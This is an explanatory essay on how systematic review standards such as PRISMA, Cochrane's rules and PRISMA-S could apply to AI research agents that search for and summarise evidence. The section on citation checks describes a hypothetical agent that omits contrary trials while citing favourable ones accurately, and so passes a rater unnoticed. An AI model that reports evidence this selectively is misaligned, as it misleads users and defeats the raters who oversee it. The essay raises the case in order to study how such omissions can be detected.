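# Systematic review reporting standards as a model for AI evidence synthesis

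## What is a systematic review, and why compare an AI answer with one?

A systematic review answers a question by using stated methods to find, select and appraise all the relevant research. Clinicians read these reviews to keep up with their specialty, and committees that write treatment guidelines often start from one. Reviewers publish their conclusion along with where they searched, which studies they rejected and why, and how much they trusted the studies they kept.

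AI assistants now do a similar job. An assistant asked whether a treatment works can search the web, open dozens of pages and write a summary with citations. AI evidence synthesis means an answer or report for which an AI system has searched for, selected and summarised the sources. The reader gets the conclusion and the citations, but seldom an account of what the system found and left out. Medical researchers have spent about three decades working out what such an account should contain.

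### The steps of a review

Page, Moher and colleagues (2021), in *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, reprint the abstract of a review that shows how systematic reviews are done. The reviewers asked whether psychological treatment for anxiety, depression and related disorders in low- and middle-income countries helps women who have experienced partner violence less than it helps other women. Reviewers often divide such a question into four parts, known as PICO: population, intervention, control group and outcome.

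Next, the team writes a protocol, the plan of the review, and fixes and dates it before the search begins. The protocol sets out which studies will count and how the team will handle their results, which makes it harder to pick studies for their findings later. The team in the example registered its review on PROSPERO, a public register.

The team then searches for studies. In this review, the team searched ten bibliographic databases, trial registries, Google Scholar and other sources up to 16 August 2019, and followed citations forwards and backwards. The search produced 8,122 records. A record is one search result, usually a title and abstract, and several records can describe the same study.

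Reviewers screen the records by discarding most on the title and abstract and reading the rest in full. *AMSTAR 2* (Shea, Reeves and colleagues, 2017), a tool for judging finished reviews, treats it as best practice for two reviewers to decide which studies are eligible. In the example, 21 studies were eligible. The team, which had also asked the original researchers for unpublished figures, had data for 15 trials.

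In the appraisal step, reviewers judge each remaining study's risk of bias, which is the chance that flaws in its methods pushed the result away from the truth. All 15 trials had a low to moderate risk. In the synthesis step, reviewers bring the results together and, where the data allow, pool them using a statistical technique called meta-analysis. A review without a meta-analysis can still be systematic.

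The pooled results contradicted the team's expectations. Treatment improved anxiety more in women who had experienced partner violence than in other women, by 0.31 on a standardised scale (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.57). The team found no difference between the groups for depression, post-traumatic stress or psychological distress. It concluded that treatment by properly trained staff works for anxiety in these women even when it isn't tailored to partner violence.

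A full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol, according to Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) in *Chapter I* of the *Cochrane Handbook for Systematic Reviews of Interventions*.

### Reporting, conduct and appraisal

A reporting standard lists what a review must disclose. The main one is PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses). In *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) warn against using the checklist to guide how a review is done or to measure its quality. A team could search a single poorly chosen database and still satisfy the PRISMA item on search strategy by describing that search in full.

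Conduct standards cover how to do the work. The best known come from Cochrane, a non-profit network of health researchers and practitioners founded in 1993. Its Handbook explains each step, and its MECIR rules (Methodological Expectations for Cochrane Intervention Reviews) turn the advice into requirements numbered C1 to C75. Some are "mandatory" and others "highly desirable". Soares-Weiser, editor in chief of the Cochrane Library, explains that authors must justify departing from a mandatory rule but not from a highly desirable one. Cochrane also had its own reporting rules until August 2023, when it retired them and endorsed PRISMA instead. The conduct rules did not change.

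An appraisal tool is a set of questions for judging how well a finished review was conducted. AMSTAR 2 has 16 questions. Whiting, Savović and colleagues (2016) introduced ROBIS, which concentrates on bias in the review itself. A review of badly biased studies can still do well on ROBIS if its authors noticed the bias and accounted for it in their conclusions.

The same step of a review looks different in each kind of document:

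| Step | PRISMA 2020: what authors disclose | Cochrane's MECIR rules: what the team does | AMSTAR 2: what a reader asks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Full search strategies for all databases, registers and websites | Search reports, dissertations, theses and conference abstracts as well as journals | Was the search comprehensive? |
| Exclusions | Studies that might appear eligible but did not get in, with the reasons | Document selection in enough detail to complete a flow diagram and a table of excluded studies | Did the authors list the excluded studies and justify leaving them out? |
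| Bias in the studies | The method of assessment, and the verdict on each study | Assess each result that feeds an outcome in the main summary table | Was the technique of assessment satisfactory? |

*Preferred reporting items for systematic reviews and meta-analyses* (Moher, Liberati and colleagues, 2009) describes the reporting and conduct of a review as distinct but closely intertwined: if a review never mentions assessing risk of bias, that may well be a sign of poor work. AMSTAR 2 is strict about this and counts an item as a "No" when the review gives no information on it.

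Good reporting is weaker evidence that a review was done well than bad reporting is that it was done badly. Shea and colleagues caution that a well-reported review may reflect its authors' writing ability more than how they conducted the review. This caution matters more for AI, since a language model can easily produce a fluent methods section regardless of what happened during the search.

### From QUOROM to PRISMA 2020

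The reporting standards began with early studies, recounted by Moher and colleagues, that found review authors disclosed too little. In 1987 Cynthia Mulrow examined 50 review articles from four leading medical journals and found that none met all of eight explicit scientific criteria. That year Sacks and colleagues checked 83 meta-analyses for 23 characteristics and found that the average paper adequately reported fewer than eight. A 1996 update found little improvement.

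That year an international group of 30 epidemiologists, clinicians, statisticians, editors and researchers drew up QUOROM (Quality of Reporting of Meta-analyses), a checklist with a flow diagram, which was published in 1999. It covered only meta-analyses of randomised trials. A second group met in Ottawa in 2005 to revise it. The revised checklist, which had 27 items, was published in 2009 as PRISMA, partly so that the name would cover systematic reviews as well as meta-analyses.

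By August 2020, more than 60,000 reports had cited PRISMA, and almost 200 journals and review organisations had endorsed it. Page and colleagues cite observational studies in which reviews that used the checklist had more complete reporting, but this could be because careful authors are more likely to use a checklist.

PRISMA 2020, which appeared in March 2021, also has 27 items, but some now have sub-items and several require more detail. Authors now give the full search strategy for every database, rather than for at least one as in the 2009 version. They state how many reviewers screened each record, whether those reviewers worked independently, and what automation tools they used. Under a new sub-item, 16b, they cite studies that might appear to meet the inclusion criteria but were excluded, and explain why. Other new items cover the certainty of the evidence, competing interests and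 the availability of data.

### How a research agent produces a cited answer

A research agent is an AI system that runs many searches, opens sources and writes a cited report with little human direction. OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit are commercial examples. They differ in speed and citation style. However, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools for research, agents of this type increasingly share one cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising.

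Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the cycle to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search sends a query to a search engine and returns the top *k* results, each with a title, a web address and a short snippet of text. A fetch returns the content of one page. The agent goes back and forth between the two, and what it has already retrieved shapes its next step. When it stops, it has an evidence pool *D* of documents *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, and the language model writes a report *r* from the user's question *q* and that pool:

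*r* = *f*(*q*, *D*)

Here *f* stands for the model. Nothing in the formula guarantees that every document in *D* leaves a mark on *r*.

A source can drop out before the writing starts. It may rank below the top *k* results, so the agent never receives it, or the agent may receive the snippet and not open the page. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a further point of loss in a system that divides the work among several agents. An orchestrator sets the search tasks, readers extract information from the pages, an aggregator combines it into short reports, and a writer composes the final text. The aggregator can discard evidence it classes as weak before it reaches the writer, and the writer can leave out material it does receive.

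A human team would call most of this work screening and would have to account for it under PRISMA, but an agent doesn't have to mention it in its report.

### What a check of the citations misses

A rater is a person or model that judges an AI's output, either to evaluate it or to supply a training signal. A rater who has only the question and the finished report, with its links, can at least check the citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) automated that check in *Cited but Not Verified*. Their software splits a report into sentences, pairs each claim with the source cited for it, and fetches the source. For each pair, it separately tests whether the link works, whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supports the claim's facts.

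The check is worth running. Across 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

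But an agent can pass every one of these tests and still leave out contrary evidence. Suppose someone asks whether standing desks reduce back pain in office workers, and the agent finds seven trials. In four, the workers with standing desks had less pain than their colleagues, and in the other three they had slightly more. The answer doesn't mention those three. It quotes the four favourable trials word for word, puts a working link after each quotation, and concludes that standing desks reduce back pain.

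A rater opens the four links, finds all four quotations, and gives the answer full marks. An answer that accurately quoted all seven trials would get the same score, because the rater checks only the claims an answer makes and so doesn't notice the three missing trials. If the score is used in training, the model gets the same reward for the one-sided answer as for the complete one.

There may have been a good reason to leave the three trials out. Perhaps they lasted only a week, or the workers in them hardly ever raised their desks. A reviewer who excluded them on those grounds would name them and give the reason, so a reader could disagree. The rater can't judge the exclusion because the answer doesn't mention the trials. Repeating the search might find them, but that would mean redoing much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

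Real agents do produce reports with this kind of weakness. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) argues that a well-cited report can still mislead, because early findings steer later queries and the agent ends up reading a selective sample. Yu and colleagues looked for this fault in 100 reports from each of two agents. GPT-5, which they used as the judge, classified 10 reports from one agent and 23 from the other as overlooking a conflict between sources or relying too heavily on some of them. The category combines these two faults, so the counts don't give a rate of omission. GPT-5 also had logs of each run, which a rater with only the finished report would not have.

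Medical reviewers deal with the same difficulty by disclosing their searches and exclusions, and the first question is whether AI assistants should do the same. The answer is not obvious, because a team that spends two years on a review has time to fill in a 27-item checklist, while someone who wants an answer this afternoon may never read one. The second question is whether raters could audit such reports, since the model that chose the sources might also be the one describing how it chose them.

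## What does a protocol written before the search prevent?

Suppose a reviewer excludes three standing-desk trials because they lasted only a week, and all three went against standing desks. Readers may wonder whether the reviewer chose that rule before or after seeing the results. If the rule appears in a dated protocol written before the search, readers can tell that it came first.

### What reviewers fix in advance

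The first 23 of Cochrane's 75 conduct rules concern the protocol. Authors must define the review's objectives in PICO terms and then set eligibility criteria for participants, interventions, comparators and study designs. They should describe a design's features instead of relying on labels, because a term like "double blind" may not make clear who didn't know which treatment participants received. They must also decide whether a study has to report a particular outcome to be eligible. This decision needs care because a trial that doesn't report pain may still have measured it.

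Authors name the most important outcomes in advance, normally including at least one benefit and one harm. The review's main summary includes no more than seven outcomes. Authors also plan the search, how they will judge risk of bias, and the synthesis, including the statistical model for any meta-analysis.

A team proposes its review to Cochrane before starting work, as Cumpston and Flemyng (2024) explain in *Planning a Cochrane review*. It later submits the protocol to Cochrane's central editorial service, which manages peer review before publication in the Cochrane Library. Editors assess the methods against a published list of questions. In 2025 they accepted 78% of protocols, according to Cochrane's *Check your work meets our standards*.

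Most systematic reviews are published outside Cochrane. Teams writing them can register a protocol on PROSPERO, a free registry that opened in 2011. It keeps an audit trail of amendments but does not peer review the protocols. PRISMA-P, a separate reporting standard published in 2015, lists what a protocol should describe, including how the team will document amendments.

Many teams still don't register or publish a protocol. *The score after 10 years of registration of systematic review protocols* found protocols for 38% of a sample of 357 reviews from 2020 and 2021.

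### How one criterion can reverse a result

Suppose the seven standing-desk trials measured back pain on a ten-point scale. In the table, a negative number means workers with standing desks had less pain than their colleagues.

| Trial | Length | Workers | Difference in pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 weeks | 100 | −0.8 |
| B | 12 weeks | 100 | −0.6 |
| C | 12 weeks | 100 | −0.4 |
| D | 6 weeks | 100 | −0.2 |
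| E | 1 week | 400 | +0.4 |
| F | 1 week | 300 | +0.4 |
| G | 1 week | 300 | +0.2 |

A simple way to pool the trials is to average their results *d*ᵢ, weighting each by its number of workers *n*ᵢ:

pooled difference = Σ *n*ᵢ*d*ᵢ / Σ *n*ᵢ

(Real meta-analyses usually weight trials by statistical precision, which depends mostly on trial size.) If the review accepts trials of any length, all seven count and the pooled difference is 140/1,400, or +0.1, so standing desks appear not to help. If the review requires at least four weeks, only trials A to D count and the pooled difference is −200/400, or −0.5, so standing desks appear to reduce pain.

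Both rules are defensible. A one-week trial mostly measures the discomfort of getting used to standing, and someone buying a desk probably cares more about later months. But workers who find standing painful may drop out of a long trial, which would make the desks look better than they are.

A review that says "we included trials lasting at least four weeks" reads the same whether the team set that rule before the search or chose it after comparing the results with and without shorter trials. A team can choose the rule afterward without being dishonest. Reviewers who expect standing desks to work will look harder for faults in trials with contrary results, and short duration is a real fault.

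Without a protocol, reviewers can also choose their primary outcome after seeing the results. Suppose a treatment has no effect on any of seven independent outcomes, and the reviewers test each at the usual 5% significance level. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. If one occurs, the reviewers can make it their primary outcome. If they had named a single primary outcome beforehand, the chance of a false positive on it would have been 5%.

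### How often finished reviews depart from their protocols

Kirkham, Altman and Williamson (2010), in *Bias Due to Changes in Specified Outcomes during the Systematic Review Process*, compared 288 new Cochrane reviews from 2006 and 2007 with their protocols. They looked for outcomes that the review authors had added, dropped, or moved between primary and secondary, and asked those authors about any change the review did not explain.

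The researchers found changes in 64 reviews (22%), and in 48 of these the changes affected a primary outcome. Only four of the 64 reviews gave a reason. The researchers contacted the 48 review teams, and 28 could recall why they had made the change. Most of the reasons did not suggest bias, such as a recommendation from editors or peer reviewers, which seven teams cited. But eight teams had changed a primary outcome after they knew the trials' results, and none of their reviews acknowledged it. The true number could be higher, since 20 teams did not reply or could not remember.

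Added and promoted outcomes were also more likely to have statistically significant results. Results were significant in 14 of 26 meta-analyses of these outcomes, compared with 67 of 206 meta-analyses of unchanged outcomes (relative risk 1.66, 95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.49). This difference would be expected if some authors chose outcomes because of their results, but the sample included only 26 meta-analyses of added or promoted outcomes.

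Later work has not settled whether the pattern is real. Cochrane's *Bias due to selective inclusion and reporting of outcomes and analyses* (2014) pooled two studies and estimated a relative risk of 1.43 (interval 0.71 to 2.85). Tricco, Cogo and colleagues (2016), in *A third of systematic reviews changed or did not specify the primary outcome*, examined 96 non-Cochrane reviews registered on PROSPERO and estimated a relative risk of 2.14 (interval 0.53 to 8.63). Both estimates are in the same direction as the first, but their intervals include 1, so they are compatible with no link.

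Systematic reviews often change their planned outcomes. In the PROSPERO sample, 31 of the 96 reviews changed their registered primary outcome, and only one gave a reason. Shah, Egan and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome reporting bias in Cochrane systematic reviews*, found changed outcomes in 150 of 350 Cochrane reviews from 2007 to 2014, or 43%. They judged 35 of the 150 to be at high risk of bias, generally because the authors had made the change after seeing results, and could find no reason for the change in another 54. Shah and colleagues also counted outcomes that authors had merely redefined, so the 43% does not mean that practice had got worse since Kirkham's study.

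*Assessing the magnitude of changes from protocol to publication* (Siebert, 2023) compared 97 Cochrane reviews with 97 PROSPERO reviews, all published in 2018, looking for changes in the population, intervention, comparison, outcomes or study types. Cochrane has required authors to report changes since 2008, and its editors have screened new reviews for this since 2013. PROSPERO reviews face no such check.

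Such changes were common in both groups, at 55% of Cochrane reviews and 67% of the others, and the difference could be due to chance. But Cochrane authors failed to report 43% of their changes, while the other authors failed to report 96%. Among major changes, such as adding a primary outcome or switching the comparison treatment, Cochrane authors left 10 of 35 unreported and the others left 44 of 46. Cochrane authors differ from others in many ways, so editorial checks may not explain the whole gap. Both groups had public protocols, though, so publishing a plan is not enough to make authors disclose departures from it.

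Reviews in some fields follow their protocols more closely. *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation*, which covers a form of light therapy, found discrepancies in 29 of 129 registered reviews and major ones in only six.

None of these studies compared reviews that had protocols with reviews that had none, so they cannot show how much bias protocols prevent. They do show that a protocol lets outsiders detect changes they could not otherwise see. This only works if the protocol is specific. In Kirkham's sample, 84 of the 288 protocols did not distinguish primary from secondary outcomes, so readers could not use them to tell whether a team had later promoted an outcome.

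Someone also has to make the comparison and act on it. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), which mostly covers clinical trials, describes an experiment in which medical journals sent peer reviewers information about a study's registration. Sending this information did not reduce discrepancies.

### Research plans as protocols for AI

Some research agents, including Google Deep Research, show the user a plan before searching. The plan is typically a list of things to look up, which the user can edit or approve. To work as a protocol, it would also have to state what counts as evidence. For the standing-desk question, it might specify randomised trials lasting at least four weeks, with back pain as the main outcome and leg discomfort as a possible harm.

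The software around the model would save a timestamped copy of the plan before the first query and show it next to the answer. A rater who learned that the agent had left out three one-week trials could then check whether the four-week minimum was in the original plan. If so, the exclusion followed a rule set before the search; otherwise, the agent should have to explain when and why it added the minimum.

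In *PARIS*, Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system for literature reviews that has some of these features. One agent directs 15 others, from scoping the question to exporting a draft, and every step saves its output to a file. The system is meant to stop three times so that a researcher can decide on borderline papers, the adequacy of the collection of studies, and the outline of the synthesis. But when the team audited two complete runs, it found that some of these decisions were missing from the record and others had been left to a delegate.

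A protocol's date is also weaker evidence for an agent's review than for a human team's. A human team can hardly redo a two-year review under a new protocol, but an agent can repeat its work in minutes. A user who disliked the answer could delete the run and start again with a plan that excludes short trials, and the new plan would still predate the new search. To prevent this, the software would have to keep abandoned runs as well as finished ones.

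The model may also have seen the trials in training, so it could already know the results even if it writes its plan before the search. Human experts have a milder version of this problem. *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviews of observational studies, accepts that reviewers often look over the literature while they write the protocol. Writing a plan in advance limits what an agent can adjust in response to the search, but it does not show that the agent started out neutral.

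### Adapting the search without hiding the change

The main objection to fixing a plan is that good searchers adapt as they learn. A searcher may learn from the first few results that researchers call the desks "sit-stand workstations", or that an early trial has a longer follow-up. An agent that ignored such leads would miss relevant studies. Adapting is risky because early findings can steer later queries, but forbidding it would make most searches worse.

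Review standards allow changes to a protocol. Replying to a critic of *Preferred reporting items for systematic review and meta-analysis protocols (PRISMA-P) 2015*, one of its developers wrote that changes "can and will occur" and that authors should be open about what they had planned. *Inconsistencies are common between non-Cochrane systematic reviews*, a conference abstract on reviews registered with PROSPERO, reports changes to the search in 41 reviews, or 95% of those examined.

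The standards are stricter about the grounds for a change. Cochrane requires authors to justify any change to eligibility criteria or outcomes, and does not let them base it on the findings. *COSMOS-E* allows reviewers to adapt a protocol to the number and type of studies available but advises against adapting it to the studies' results. One of the PARIS runs included a permitted change. At the checkpoint on whether the collection was adequate, the collection contained only one study from before 2023, and the improvements chosen there raised the number to 19.

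*Association of Lower-Limb Asymmetry with Falls, Physical Performance and Frailty* (2026) discloses when the reviewers made several decisions about their analysis. They had planned a meta-analysis if the data allowed, but the studies had no common effect measure, so they summarised the direction of each effect instead. They also merged some categories after extracting the data. They state that they made both decisions before preparing any summary of the results. They added one analysis after examining the data and labelled it as post hoc.

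An agent could report its deviations in the same way, giving the original rule, the new one, and what it had already read when it made the change. But an agent often learns a study's design and results at the same time. The abstract that states that a trial lasted one week will usually also state that the workers had more pain. Human reviewers who screen abstracts face the same problem.

Cochrane suggests that authors who make decisions late may add a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the synthesis under different rules to see whether the answer changes. This takes an agent little work. In the standing-desk example, it could report both +0.1 and −0.5, showing the user that the answer depends on whether one-week trials are included.

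## Can a reported search be repeated?

A protocol can commit a team to searching certain databases, but readers who want to check the search need to know exactly what the team typed. Reviewers usually search databases of journal articles with Boolean queries, which combine terms using AND, OR and NOT. A short query for the standing-desk question might have three lines:

1. "standing desk\*" OR "height-adjustable desk\*"
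2. "back pain" OR backache
3. line 1 AND line 2

The asterisk stands for any ending, so "desk\*" also matches "desks". OR widens a search and AND narrows it. If the team searches titles and abstracts, line 3 returns every record that mentions back pain and at least one of these desks. A record either matches or it doesn't, so anyone who runs the query on the same collection gets the same records.

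Real queries are much longer. Specialist librarians can spend weeks on one, according to *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (Wang, Scells and colleagues, 2025).

### What authors should report

In *PRISMA-S* (2021), Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues extended PRISMA with a 16-item standard for reporting searches. They collected 405 possible items from 61 sources and shortened the list through surveys of specialists, a conference and public comments.

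Seven items cover where the review team searched. The team names each database and the platform used to reach it, says whether it searched several databases at once, and lists any study registries. It also describes any websites or printed sources it browsed, citations it followed, experts or companies it contacted, and other methods, such as looking through its own files. The platform matters because at least ten platforms offer MEDLINE, a large database of medical research, and they handle queries differently.

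Six items cover the queries. Authors supply every query, copied and pasted exactly as run. They state and justify any limits, such as language, and cite any ready-made filters or strategies from earlier reviews that they reused. They also explain how they updated the search and give the date they last ran it. The other three items cover peer review of the search, the number of records from each source, and the method of removing duplicates.

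One published example comes from a review of professionalism on social media. Its entry for the database Embase gives the platform, the date (19 January 2017), the number of records (692) and the full query, which limits results to English and excludes conference abstracts. A reader with access to Embase could paste in the query and compare the results.

Other methods are harder to repeat. Google may personalise its results and shows at most 1,000, and reviewers often stop well before that. In another of the examples, the team screened only the first 20. Databases also offer "related articles" features whose algorithms are secret. Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues accept that nobody may be able to reproduce such searches exactly, but still want authors to report the tool and any cut-off.

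### How often a repeat succeeds

Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, examined 453 database searches from a random sample of 100 reviews that appeared in MEDLINE in November 2021. They checked whether each search report included six key PRISMA-S items: the database name, any multi-database searching, the full strategy, limits, dates and the total number of records. They counted a search as reproduced if rerunning it returned within 10% of the original number of records.

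Only 22 searches (4.9%) had all six items, and the researchers could reproduce 47 (10.4%). For six searches, the new result count differed from the reported one by more than 1,000%. Only one of the 100 reviews gave enough detail to be fully reproduced.

At least 25 of the 47 reproduced searches must have lacked one of the six items, so a search can sometimes be repeated from an incomplete report. But finding a similar number of records doesn't guarantee finding the same ones. The study is also a weak test of PRISMA-S, which came out in January 2021, probably after many of these teams had run their searches.

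An earlier study reported higher figures, but its test was easier. *Reproducibility of Search Strategies Is Poor in Systematic Reviews* (Koffel and Rethlefsen, 2016) examined 272 reviews from 2012 in leading paediatrics, cardiology and surgery journals. The researchers judged whether each report gave enough detail to repeat the searches, but did not run them. By this measure, 22% of reviews had at least one reproducible search, and 13% had one for every database. Most reviews (91%) listed search terms, but only 33% gave a full strategy showing how the terms were combined. Authors often gave a single strategy for all their databases.

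In paediatrics, 42% of reviews had at least one reproducible search, compared with 11% in surgery. The field was the only significant predictor after the researchers accounted for other factors, including whether a librarian took part and whether the journal endorsed a reporting guideline. *A meta-review of transparency and reproducibility-related reporting practices in published meta-analyses* found that only 37 of 99 meta-analyses of psychological treatments reported every detail needed to repeat the search.

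### Checking whether the search was any good

A repeatable search can still be a poor one. The standing-desk query above leaves out "sit-stand workstation", so repeating it would miss the same trials every time. A team can ask a second librarian to check the query for such mistakes before running it. PRESS (Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies) is a guideline for this check. The *PRESS 2015 Evidence-Based Checklist*, published by Canada's Drug Agency (CDA-AMC), has six elements. The faults in the right-hand column are invented examples.

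| Element | One question the second librarian asks | A fault this could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Translation of the research question | Are the concepts too narrow or too broad? | Requiring "office workers", which drops trials that call them "employees" |
| Boolean and proximity operators | Could NOT remove relevant records? | NOT "neck pain", which drops trials that measured both neck and back pain |
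| Subject headings (standard terms that indexers attach to records) | Are any relevant headings missing? | No heading for low back pain |
| Text words | Does the search include all synonyms and spellings? | No "sit-stand workstation" |
| Spelling, syntax and line numbers | Does the final line leave out any earlier line by mistake? | A line of synonyms that the search never uses |
| Limits and filters | Are the limits right for this question? | A date limit that removes early trials |

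A team can also test its query on studies it already knows about. Relative recall is the share of an already known set of relevant studies that the search finds:

relative recall = known relevant studies found / all known relevant studies

Suppose earlier reviews had identified the seven standing-desk trials, A to G, and the abstracts of E and G use only the term "sit-stand workstation". The query lacks that term, so it finds five of the seven trials, a relative recall of 71%. Pooling those five, weighted by number of workers, gives a difference in pain of −80/700, or about −0.1. All seven gave +0.1, so the missing synonym reverses the result. Adding it to the query raises relative recall to 100%.

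Sensitivity, the share of all relevant records that a search finds, would be more informative, but nobody knows how many relevant records exist. Suppose earlier reviewers had missed seven more trials, and the original query found two of them. Its sensitivity would be 7/14, or 50%, well below its relative recall. The known studies may be the easiest to find. A team that takes its search terms from the known studies and then tests the query on those same studies will inflate its score further.

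Some evidence suggests that peer review improves searches. *The impact of the peer review of literature search strategies* (Spry and Mierzwinski-Urban, 2018) compared searches before and after peer review for a sample of 200 rapid reviews by CADTH, as Canada's drug agency was then called. The revised searches found extra records in 75% of cases. Only 4% of those extra records were studies that the reviews went on to include, but most records from broad searches are irrelevant. In the two collections of reviews that Wang and colleagues used, 2% to 3% of the records retrieved by human-written queries were relevant.

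Spry and Mierzwinski-Urban acknowledge that some revisions may have lost relevant records, and that the original searches were quick and not designed for high sensitivity. Duffy and Lefebvre, who appraised the study, add that all the reviews dated from 2009. The study therefore provides little evidence of how much the 2015 checklist would improve a more careful search. *Improving peer review of systematic reviews* describes a randomised trial of librarians as journal peer reviewers, but these librarians see a manuscript only after the search is over.

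### Boolean queries written by models

Language models can also write Boolean queries. Researchers usually score these queries by relative recall, the percentage they find of the studies that human reviewers have already judged relevant. Wang and colleagues tested ten models this way on two collections of reviews. Human-written queries found 84% of the relevant studies in the first collection and 72% in the second. Queries from OpenAI's o1 found 65% in the first, and queries from the older GPT-3.5 found 64% in the second when the model was given relevant studies to work from.

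The models' queries tended to be narrower. About 11% of what o1 retrieved with its best prompt was relevant, compared with 2% for the human queries. A narrow search saves reading time, but the screeners never see the studies it misses. *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science* (2026) warns that these studies are hard to recover later.

The procedure around the model also made a large difference. In an earlier study, GPT-3.5 with a simple prompt found only 8% of the relevant studies in the first collection. Wang and colleagues got 34% with the same model and prompt. One reason was that the earlier researchers had not checked whether the queries worked, and many retrieved nothing. Wang and colleagues had the model retry up to 20 times if a query was malformed or returned no records.

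The models in these tests are now well out of date. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies*, Nasser (2026) had a model break the question into PICO elements, expand the terms and then write the query. Average recall was 90%. Nasser's test used part of a different dataset, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from working in steps.

Anyone can repeat a search that a model has run if the query was saved, because the database applies it in the same way as a librarian's. The model may write a different query next time, but librarians also differ from one another. *Sensitivity and Precision of Search Strategies* compared ways of building searches and found substantial variation between librarians. An agent that searched PubMed with Boolean queries could therefore report its search as fully as a human team.

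### Why an agent's web search changes

Research agents often use web search engines, where a small change in ranking can push a page out of the results the agent receives. In *VistaHop* (2026), a test of search agents, the text search returns only three Google results per query.

Search rankings change over time. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a model trained for deep research, reports that a search engine returned noticeably different results when the same queries were sent twice within a short interval, and that the differences were larger a week later. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) explains that Tavily, a web search service, doesn't disclose its index or ranking model and can update them without notice. Nobody can repeat an agent's run exactly on such a service.

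Researchers often measure the overlap between two lists with the Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across the two lists. Two lists of 100 items with 46 in common have an index of 46/154, or about 0.3. *On YouTube Search API Use in Research* (2025) found overlap as low as this after three months of repeating searches restricted to past dates. Deleted videos could not explain the change, because later searches also returned videos that had been missing before.

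The agent's queries also change from run to run. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) repeatedly sent 651 questions about US home internet to a small ChatGPT model with web search. Between two runs on the same day, the Jaccard overlap was 2.7% for the queries and 15% for the cited pages. Readers could not have recovered most of the pages by pasting the queries into Google, because 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were absent from Google's top 50 results for every query behind the answer. A useful report of an AI search would therefore have to name the search engine as well as the queries, much as authors following PRISMA-S name the platform.

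Longer reports can overlap even less. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's Deep Research the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. The median report cited 79 web addresses, but the median overlap between two reports was just over 0.01, or about two shared addresses for reports of that length. The overlap was 0.12 for the organisations, products and other named things in the reports.

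This was a single prompt on a broad topic, and different web addresses can lead to the same information. Overlap was highest for categories with few well-known members, such as hacking groups, and close to zero for security products. Trials of standing desks are limited in number, so an agent asked about them would probably cite more of the same sources each time.

### Whether the conclusions change too

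Repeated runs can differ in their conclusions as well as their sources. Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, ran an agent built on the open model Qwen3-235B ten times on each of 20 questions that had a checkable answer. Two runs on the same question gave different answers 62% of the time. The search service returned consistent results for identical queries, so most of the variation probably came from the model. It could write different queries, summarise the same page differently or draw a different conclusion from the same notes.

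In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the researchers added randomness to one step at a time. It affected the final report more when added early in a run, since each step builds on the last. They then tried to make the larger agent steadier by requiring it to write its notes and reasoning in a fixed format and, early in the run, to use only search queries shared by several drafts. Disagreement between runs fell from 62% to 38%, and accuracy rose from 24% to 36%. The steadier agent was still wrong most of the time, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that an answer is right.

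Broader summaries may vary less. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that AI search tools covered largely the same topics over time even as their sources changed. In Chen and Koudas's data, when two brands appeared in answers to the same question, the one that usually came first did so about 80% of the time.

If repeated runs find different sources but reach the same conclusion, that conclusion probably doesn't depend on which sources the agent found. But the model may also be repeating what it learned in training. In 46% of cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that was not in the question, the brand did not appear on any page it cited either. Repeated runs of one model are therefore not independent checks in the way that reviews by separate teams would be.

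### Repeating a search and opening a stored copy

*Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) lists three things a repeatable search can mean: a user gets the same results on a later day, a colleague gets them too, and a published strategy leads to a fixed set of results. One way to achieve all three is to time-stamp the documents in an index, so that software can run an old query on the collection as it stood at the time. This works if the owner of the collection keeps its history, which users of a commercial web search engine can't do for themselves.

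AI systems can save what the search engine returned. *SciHazard* (2026), a safety test for AI models, relies on live web searches and stores the full response to each one, including the ranked addresses and snippets. When someone reruns the test, the software uses the stored response, so the evidence stays the same even if the web has changed. It searches the web only if it has no stored response. Human teams can preserve their searches too, and PRISMA-S includes guidance on depositing search data in online repositories.

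A stored copy of the search results shows what the agent received. Suppose an answer about standing desks leaves out trial E. If E is in the stored results, the agent received it. If it isn't, a rater who has only the stored copy can't tell that the trial exists, and E would still be missing after rerunning the saved queries on the saved responses. Finding E takes a new search, preferably with other terms or in another database.

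If a rater relies only on a new search and it finds trial E, the rater knows that the answer is incomplete but not why. The agent may have seen the trial and ignored it, or the search engine may not have returned it that day. An agent that uses both databases and the web should therefore publish its Boolean queries so that others can rerun them, and keep a copy of its web results because others may never be able to retrieve them.

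## Who decides what to exclude, and is the list published?

A search for standing-desk trials might return 2,000 records, most of them irrelevant. When reviewers screen these by title and abstract, they discard only records that are clearly off topic. If a study's eligibility is unclear from the abstract, they usually keep the record until someone can check the full text against every criterion.

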